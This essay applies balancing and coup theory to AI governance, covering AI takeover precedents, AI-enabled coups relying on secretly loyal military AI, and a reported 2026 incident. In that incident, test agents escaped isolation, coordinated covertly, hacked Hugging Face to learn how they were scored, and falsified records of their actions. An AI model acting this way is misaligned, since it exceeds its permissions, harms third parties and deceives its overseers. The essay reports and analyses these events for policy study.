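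The Tlaxcalans were balancing by Walt's definition, because they allied against the state that threatened them most. Fear of Spain probably influenced them in 1519, after the Spanish had defeated them, but it explains much less in 1520, when they could have finished off the beaten Spanish army. The rewards they negotiated fit Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit, but bandwagoners join the side likely to win, and the Spanish did not look likely to win after their defeat.

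Kaufman and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which only resistance to the state that might dominate the whole system counts as balancing. Under that rule, whether the Tlaxcalans were balancing depends on when the judgment is made. In 1520, as far as anyone in Tlaxcala could tell, that state was the Mexica empire, but we now know that it was Spain. The Tlaxcalans seem to have thought they were balancing against a nearer enemy, and they ended up subordinate to a new empire. A government that gave an AI system control of its defences to keep up with a neighbour could make the same mistake.

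### The conquests as precedents for AI takeover

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, used the conquests of Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, as precedents for a takeover by AI. He argued that a small group with only somewhat better technology and strategic skill can take over a region with a vastly larger population, even if the group knows little about the region and is fighting among itself. Because the three successes came so close together, he doubted that luck or individual genius could explain them.

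A critic objected that disease was the main cause. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. In Africa, where people had more resistance to European diseases, Europeans conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, after they had quinine to protect them from malaria.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had killed 90% of the people in Mexico and Peru, a numerical advantage of 10,000 to 1 would still have been 1,000 to 1. The critic thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command and barely functions. They disagree about how much of a population's power survives such a loss, which can't be determined from the number of survivors alone.

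In Mexico, the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés a year before smallpox reached the centre of the country in the autumn of 1520. The disease killed people on both sides and badly weakened the Mexica before the siege of Tenochtitlan. But most of the soldiers who took the city were Indigenous, so it is misleading to compare a few hundred Spaniards with millions of Mexicans. This suggests that an AI system might not need an enormous lead to become dangerous if it could offer its help to one side in an existing quarrel.

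### Coups and the side that will win

A general who attempts a coup also depends on what others expect. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half the attempts failed. Singh argues that few officers want to fight their own countrymen, so most try to join whichever side they think will win. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

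A plotter therefore needs to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anybody objects. Each officer who keeps quiet makes the claim more believable to the rest.

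The same method can defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, citing Singh's study). The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

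A failed attempt can also discourage later ones. In the model from *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers who see a regime survive one coup attempt learn that it is strong. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal. AI regulators could become similarly reluctant to act if one of them tried and failed to take a powerful developer's model off the market.

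Orbach accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. When Japanese officers rebelled in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Soldiers considered him divine, and few would defy him. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's own cases ended when mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

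These objections show that convictions matter, partly because they affect whom people expect to win. A Japanese officer didn't need to revere the emperor to see that most of the army did. The objections also suggest that a false impression of unanimity is harder to create when people have many sources of news. Anthropic's public refusal in February 2026 helped counter such an impression by showing other suppliers that at least one company would say no. The penalty that followed a day later also showed them what could happen to a company that refused.

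### Leaders who no longer need followers

So far, every leader in this history has needed other people. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and a general needs officers who will at least stay out of the way. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the rest of society to keep the country running. One military government in Ghana had to give up power because so many people were dissatisfied with it.

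Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. Davidson explained the reasoning in an interview with Filan, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He is most worried about executive coups, in which an elected head of government gradually removes the limits on their power, as in Venezuela. Such coups are rare in established democracies, but military coups are even rarer there.

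A head of government who controlled the most capable AI systems and kept them from his opponents would have better advice at every stage of the struggle with courts and legislatures. He could also use AI to replace the people who might refuse to help him. At present he has to justify each step to officials and supporters who have some standards of their own, but he would not have to persuade an AI system that followed his instructions.

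The armed forces are the clearest example. Davidson thinks an American president would get very little help from today's soldiers in a coup, since they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. But if robots replaced the soldiers, current law might allow the robots to be programmed to obey the president alone. The dispute over Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is relevant because a weapon that needs a human operator leaves somebody in a position to refuse.

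A leader would not have to replace everyone to seize power. Davidson told Filan that it could be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might choose inaction because it seems cautious, but it would let the 10% seize power.

Officers and officials can refuse a leader's orders because he needs their work, and he rewards them for the same reason. Once machines can do that work, officers and officials are less able to resist, and the leader has much less reason to keep his promises to them. Those who helped him into power might end up no better off than those who opposed him.

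The argument depends on AI systems that can reliably replace soldiers and officials, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. A leader who dismissed his human followers would also have to trust the systems that replaced them, and few people would be left to help him if those systems disobeyed. Filan suggested that AI systems whose loyalties were as varied as people's would be harder to use for a coup.

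People whose work a leader still needs have the most power before AI systems can replace them, and they would have good reason to refuse to build those systems. But an engineer who refuses alone will probably lose the job to someone else. So engineers may build the systems even if they would all be worse off under a leader with such systems, unless enough of them expect the others to refuse.

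## Why institutions that could resist often fail to

Those engineers fail because none of them can succeed alone. Some institutions fail even though they could succeed alone. In March 1936 France had a much stronger army than Germany, yet it let German troops march into the Rhineland. The US Congress could require every American AI developer to accept outside audits, whatever other countries did. Schweller developed his theory of underbalancing for cases like these and looks for the explanation in domestic politics.

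His definition covers only a state that can't appease the aggressor and whose own efforts are essential to stopping it, so a small country that ignores a distant threat doesn't qualify. AI companies fit the aggressor's role awkwardly, because they usually obey a law once it exists. With them, the equivalent failure is when a government sees a serious danger and has the power to make or enforce a rule against it, but doesn't.

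### The will and the ability to resist

Schweller explains underbalancing with four variables, two of which govern a state's willingness to resist. The first, elite consensus, is how far policymakers agree that a threat exists and agree on how serious it is and what to do about it. The second, elite cohesion, is how united they are in general. A leadership split by party, religion or rivalry between departments may fail to act even on a danger that all its members see.

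A state's ability to resist depends on social cohesion and on how secure its government is in office. Social cohesion is the solidarity that makes people willing to make sacrifices for one another. A government that expects to fall next month will struggle to raise taxes or call up reservists, and an unpopular one may be afraid to arm its own population.

Interwar France did badly on all four. Its leaders divided into three camps over Hitler. Optimists thought he was bluffing, and realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed he was dangerous, but were willing to let him take eastern Europe to keep the peace in the west. Class and ideology divided politicians and the public, and some on the French right feared the socialist Léon Blum more than Hitler. The prime minister changed 35 times. When German troops entered the Rhineland, a caretaker government was in charge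 and an election was seven weeks away. The army advised that driving the Germans out could require general mobilisation, which no minister wanted to order just before a vote.

Christensen and Snyder explained French passivity by a belief that defenders had the advantage, and Savic and Shirkey explained it by the hope of being better armed later. Both pairs treat France as a single actor that made a calculation. Schweller argues that there was no single calculation, so French policy mixed balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement. The Rhineland crisis partly supports his view, because France was already stronger and had little reason to wait. But the French army also greatly overestimated the German force, so error explains part of what happened.

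Britain in the 1930s shows that agreeing about a danger isn't enough to ensure a full response. British leaders eventually agreed that Germany threatened them, but some wanted a firmer version of appeasement while Churchill wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Leaders also feared that full rearmament would upset a public that wanted social spending during the Depression. They strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences, mainly to stop bombing raids, and put off much of the rest of rearmament.

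### Hindsight and missing coding rules

Comparing France across two periods should be a better test than comparing it with another country, because the neighbour and the geography stay the same. Schweller argues that France was too divided between 1877 and 1898 to balance effectively against Germany. Republicans feared that a bigger army would help the Church and the royalists return to power. After 1898 the Church and the royalists lost their influence, the economy grew quickly, and France prepared more seriously for a German attack.

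The dates are a problem for Schweller's argument, though. France ratified its alliance with Russia in 1894, in the middle of the period when it was supposedly too divided to counter Germany, and that alliance did more than anything else to restore the balance of power. Schweller could reply that domestic division mainly held back military spending, but his theory would then explain less than it seems to.

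In E-International Relations' *Review* of Schweller's book, McKay Stangler objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose once we know the outcome. Schweller admits that inferring intentions from behaviour is hard without hindsight, but says his framework can work in real time. Stangler isn't fully persuaded, and also finds the book's idea of a "national will" to gather power too vague.

The four variables have a similar weakness, because they lack clear coding rules. For example, it is unclear how many factions make an elite fragmented. France had three camps in the 1930s, but most democracies have at least three opinions about any serious threat. A historian who knows that France fell in 1940 will probably notice its divisions more than those of a country that won.

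Unity can also make a state reckless. Schweller describes 1860s Paraguay as extraordinarily cohesive. It attacked Brazil and Argentina, which were divided and slow to respond, and lost the war disastrously. So a government that scores well on all four variables may be more likely to act against an AI company, but it won't necessarily act wisely.

### Rulers who fear something else more

Schweller's divided governments fail to decide, but two other accounts describe weak governments that choose to side with a strong power because it helps them stay in office. Deborah Larson argues that joining a great power can stop that power from subverting the government, undermine domestic rivals, bring in economic help and give a shaky regime "an aura of invincibility". An unpopular government might similarly hope that a new data centre and a photograph with a famous AI executive would make it look competent.

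Steven David's theory of omnibalancing holds that rulers in poor and unstable countries respond to every threat to their own survival, from inside the country as well as outside. Coups were a bigger danger to many of them than invasion. David counted at least 183 successful coups in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985. A ruler may therefore appease a lesser enemy to deal with a worse one.

One of David's cases is Ethiopia in the 1970s. Mengistu Haile Mariam's government faced a rebellion in Eritrea and an invasion by Somalia, which the Soviet Union had armed. Mengistu asked the Soviet Union for help. It changed sides, and Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped him defeat the Somalis.

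As Schweller points out, Walt has good replies to both accounts. Governments with little legitimacy and feeble institutions are weak, and Walt already expected weak states to bandwagon more. Siding with a lesser threat to meet a greater one is also a form of balancing against the greater one. But Walt's theory leaves out David's point that an alliance can help a ruler survive while making the country less likely to.

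American debates about AI contain similar reasoning. A government might accept that AI companies are dangerous and still leave them alone because it fears China more. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a September 2026 hearing on AI agents split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

This argument is stronger against some checks than others. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and a safety test delays each new model by three weeks. If China never pauses for tests, the delay shortens the lead by about an eighth, which a government could reasonably worry about. But requiring a company to report serious incidents would hardly slow it at all. A government that cites fear of China to reject both rules probably has another reason for rejecting the reporting rule.

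Two of the Trump administration's other decisions also suggest that it does not put the race with China above everything else. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, though supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. A few months later, the administration tried to cut off Anthropic, one of the country's best AI developers, from government work.

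Omnibalancing is also risky if the lesser threat grows in the meantime. A government that puts off restricting its AI companies until it has beaten China may by then depend on them too much to restrict them.

### Scoring the United States and the European Union

To apply the four variables to AI, we need coding rules, and Schweller doesn't supply any that fit. The table turns each variable into a question. Other questions would be just as defensible, and some would lead to different conclusions.

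| Variable | Coding rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Do leaders of the main parties or lawmaking bodies back the same binding rules for frontier developers? | No | Yes, in the AI Act |
| Elite cohesion | Is any part of government trying to undo another part's AI rules? | Yes, so cohesion is low | No, so cohesion is fairly high |
| Social cohesion | Do supporters of rival parties want broadly similar AI policies? | Yes, in most polls | Hard to say across 27 countries |
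| Security in office | Could backing an AI rule plausibly cost officials their jobs within a year? | Yes, for legislators who faced voters in November 2026 | No, since the Commission's term runs until 2029 |

By these rules, the United States mostly lacks the will to check its AI companies. Its public would apparently accept more regulation, but its politicians disagree about what to do and some work against each other. The EU has more will, but the unit that evaluates models has a small staff, a problem that none of the four questions would detect. When Schweller wrote about a state's ability to act, he was thinking of soldiers and taxes, but a regulator of frontier AI mainly needs engineers.

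The answer on American social cohesion also depends on which question is asked. If the question were whether Americans trust their government enough to give it new powers, most observers would say no.

### Postponement, pre-emption and election money

We can't tell from a low score why a government holds back. It may depend on the companies, or it may honestly believe that a rule costs too much. Signs of capture or dependence include officials getting all their cost estimates from the companies, or changing course after a company offers a benefit or threatens a loss. An ordinary disagreement about costs seems more likely if officials can point to a specific problem with the rule and would accept another way of reaching the same goal.

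The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job or loan applicants. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. But officials could also justify a delay by pointing out that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and it left the Commission's new powers over frontier models in place. If the largest AI developers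 had captured the Commission, it would probably have weakened the rules on frontier models first.

The postponement looks mostly like a disagreement about costs and timing, although lobbying may well have lengthened it. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence of capture.

In the United States, the fight has been over whether states can regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws.

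There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a small company can't easily follow fifty different ones. But the House bill would have removed state checks without putting a federal safety rule in their place. The executive order did ask officials to draft a national framework for Congress. One of those officials was the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the policy served his investments. Many people with no such investments also dislike having fifty sets of rules.

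The near-unanimous Senate vote counts against the idea that AI companies control Congress. But the vote only left states free to make their own rules, which was easy for senators to support. To pass a federal rule, they would have to agree on its content.

Election spending can affect Schweller's fourth variable by making individual legislators less secure in office. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill.

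In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry therefore wasn't united, and a donor may simply help candidates who already agree with it. The main danger is that a legislator who watches a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign may decide not to introduce a bill at all. This is harder to observe, because nobody records unwritten bills. We would learn more by comparing what the same legislators proposed before and after such campaigns than by adding up the donations.

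### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of visible event that might overcome these divisions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal its answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. Some also worked on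 falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. The direct damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but that its other public models and applications were unaffected.

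Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI invited them in, gave them more than a thousand full records of what individual agents had done, and twice asked them back when they needed more records. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

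OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, left out earlier incidents during training and a later attack on its own systems, and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. They also say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

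The investigators depended on the company they were investigating for access, much like the regulator that borrows its inspectors, though they were unusually frank about their position and their report plainly wasn't a whitewash. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff. Unless a law requires it, each company can decide whether to grant any of this access.

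### What governments did about it

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Two days later, the White House was "monitoring" it (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities force a company to shut down a model (TechNews, 2026, *OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻，白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案*).

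At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Two weeks later, CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds had asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing.

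The shock therefore produced some agreement between the parties that AI agents were a danger, but much less on the remedy. In early December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). This resembles Britain in the 1930s, when leaders came to agree about Germany but still couldn't agree on a strategy.

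The Republican complaint has some merit, but existing law may not work. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found no clear answer on who is liable. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

Abroad, the EU had the strongest powers, but they took effect only after the break-in. The AI Office sent its first requests for information soon afterward. It would probably have sent some around then anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the incident prompted them.

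### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety staff were another possible check. By 2 October, news had emerged that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

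The researchers disagreed. Korbak said that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

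OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so it is hard to judge between these accounts. A company that lets outsiders examine its models has good reason to control what they see, and a serious leak could make it less willing to let them in again. But if staff can lose their jobs over ordinary conversations with an investigator, the investigator will learn less. OpenAI could help its case by saying which conversations with outside evaluators it allows. Whatever its motive, the remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after the company's most embarrassing incident, and some will probably be more careful about what they tell METR.

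### California goes to court

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

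According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta's office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. If the figures are right, an authority with legal powers learned of over 50 incidents that OpenAI's voluntary reports had left out. OpenAI's defence also raises the question of how many incidents its competitors have had, and no comparable investigation has made them disclose the number.

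The financial penalty could be small or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for each person reached by misleading statements, the total could run into billions. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which would check the company much more directly than a fine.

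California brought this case under its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than a new AI law, so the federal campaign against state AI laws may not reach it. The case also shows that a state can still act when national politicians can't agree, an advantage of divided government that Schweller's theory tends to miss.

It is too early to conclude that Congress has failed to respond. Congress passed a major law on corporate accounting about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but took 22 months to pass its main financial reform after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, which did far less damage than either collapse. If Congress has still passed nothing by mid-2028, slow procedure will no longer be a good explanation, and Schweller's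 explanation will look considerably stronger.

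## Middle powers choosing between the United States, China and each other

People outside the United States depend on many of the AI companies that Congress could regulate, but they can't vote Congress out if it does nothing. Some of them live in middle powers, states with substantial resources that can't match the United States or China in frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines middle powers as jurisdictions that have some say in how developers deploy models, because of their markets or regional influence, but host no frontier developer. They therefore can't control how developers create the models.

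### Four choices

A middle power can side with the United States or China, hedge between them, build its own capacity, or join other middle powers to limit both. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, groups the options similarly and describes what each requires.

| Choice | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Side with one leader | Something the leader wants, such as money, energy or a useful location, and written terms of access | The leader's priorities change |
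| Hedge | Engineers who can combine several suppliers' systems, and contracts that make switching possible | Higher costs, and suspicion from every side |
| Build its own capacity | A product that others can't easily replace, and years of investment | It picks the wrong product, or a foreign company buys the firm |
| Join a coalition | A shared fear, trust, and some way to hold members to their promises | Members make separate deals |

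Few middle powers could build frontier models. Segal is unsure whether they can achieve AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models. A more realistic aim is to control one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains poorly because it has no cohesive chip policy. Britain lost a similar asset in 2014 when Google bought the AI company DeepMind for over $500 million, though many people at the time saw the sale as a compliment to British research.

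Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should instead compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht has also argued that the pursuit of sovereignty leaves states on a "permanent periphery". Competing at adaptation is good advice for a country that mainly wants economic growth, but it does not stop a supplier from cutting the country off. A cutoff will also do more damage the better the country has adapted to foreign AI.

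### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that a middle power bets its security on events it can't control when it sides with a superpower racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. It works only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of the AI it builds and avoids a major war with a rival that sees defeat coming. The superpower must then respect its ally's sovereignty, and the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if it didn't.

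Suppose the patron has a 50% chance of winning. If it wins, it has a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, then an 80% chance of avoiding a great war, and then a 50% chance of keeping its word. The ally's chance of keeping its sovereignty is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 14%.

These odds are invented, but they show that the weakest part of the wager is the patron's promise. If the patron were 80% likely to keep its word, the result would rise to about 22%. Removing all risk of war would raise it only to 17.5%.

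A 14% chance is low, but a neutral state would face the same dangers of war and runaway AI. Its one advantage is that it doesn't need a particular side to win, only for the winner to leave it alone. If the chance of that is 25%, and both superpowers are equally careful, neutrality also gives a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25). With these numbers, the wager beats neutrality only if the winner is more than twice as likely to spare a state that sided with it as to spare a neutral one. That could well be true, but a government should have some reason to believe it before giving up its independence.

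The biggest assumption behind this arithmetic in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, every important capability will depend on one factor, how good a state's best AI is at improving AI. The leading state's advantage would then keep growing until it could overpower everyone else. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* disputes this. It argues that armies adapt to their enemies, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, and that AI would run into many of the same obstacles that already make decisive victories difficult.

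Suppose there is only a 30% chance that AI proves so decisive. An ally has a 14% chance of keeping its sovereignty if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.9, or about 67%. Most governments that have sided with the United States probably expect an ordinary alliance with a powerful country, and may not have thought much about the possibility that AI proves decisive.

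Some middle powers have more power than the wager implies. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI project by withholding chips or the machines that make them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will replace these suppliers within a few years, so the threat would have to work soon. A few other middle powers have nuclear weapons. But a government can't carry out a nuclear threat a little at a time, and few rivals would believe it would risk its own destruction over a vague limit on AI research.

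### The United Arab Emirates and Stargate

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has sided with the United States on AI in return for chips. In May 2025 both countries' presidents attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a one-gigawatt data centre, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's main AI company, leads the project with American partners.

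Construction is still at an early stage. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts (4% of the planned campus) should start operating before the end of the year.

The United States gave the UAE much better access to chips in July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the Emirati government and two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without individual licences. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or special approval. Varghese explains in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that American developers and cloud companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, can also supply their Emirati subsidiaries freely.

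The UAE got this in return for helping the United States in the war with Iran and promising to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. The two Emirati companies must also become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. G42 reportedly plans to become one, with mostly American owners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

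This case partly fits Walt's description of bandwagoning. The exchange doesn't look very unequal, since experts think the chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But a country that lets its main AI company become American gives the US government legal power over that company, which would be hard to undo. The UAE's place in AI therefore seems subordinate, even if it negotiated good terms.

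The deal also gives the UAE some protection if Washington breaks its promise, because the United States can stop new shipments but can't easily take back chips already running in Abu Dhabi. This worries American critics. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran didn't prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove suspected "an illegal pay-to-play scheme" because of financial ties between Tahnoon and President Trump. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

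In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, also writes that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, writes that the Gulf states have relied so heavily on Nvidia's chips that turmoil at the company could upset their plans, whatever Washington does.

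### Britain, Japan and the cutoff of June 2026

In June 2026, Britain lost access to two American AI models despite its long alliance with the United States. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models at the time, days after their release. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

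Britain and the EU both asked for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cites reports that the Trump administration would refuse the British request. European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Washington made no commitment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

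The United States may have had a good reason for the cutoff. If people could bypass the safeguards on a model that is very good at hacking, stopping access for a few weeks would protect the allies too. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the government was being careful so that friends and partners "didn't … get attacked". But the allies couldn't judge whether the cutoff was justified, and they had no say in when it would end.

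Britain was one of seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. It began in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The situation became more awkward on 25 June, when 35 countries signed a related statement on AI in Washington while the two models were still switched off. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg telling the gathering that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

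The signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* said they would champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and work to expand access to computing power, but the statement does not guarantee anyone access to a model. The United States also runs an American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of a "full" set of American AI technology abroad. Helberg has called the program the country's signature AI diplomacy and said the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" that other countries apply beyond their borders, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

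These signatures are weak evidence of bandwagoning, even though they came during the cutoff, because signing committed members to little. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding and unfocused. The EU is a member too, and its new powers to inspect and restrict frontier models still took effect in August. The evidence would be stronger if a member weakened a rule like that in return for access.

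The cutoff probably did more than the summit to change European opinion. French and Dutch politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for more European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the United States had undermined its own export programme. A visible, harmful act seems to have provoked opposition that years of growing dependence had not, as Levy and Thompson's theory of sea powers would suggest. But Europe would still have to build data centres to gain that control, and access to the models was restored before anyone had to find a replacement.

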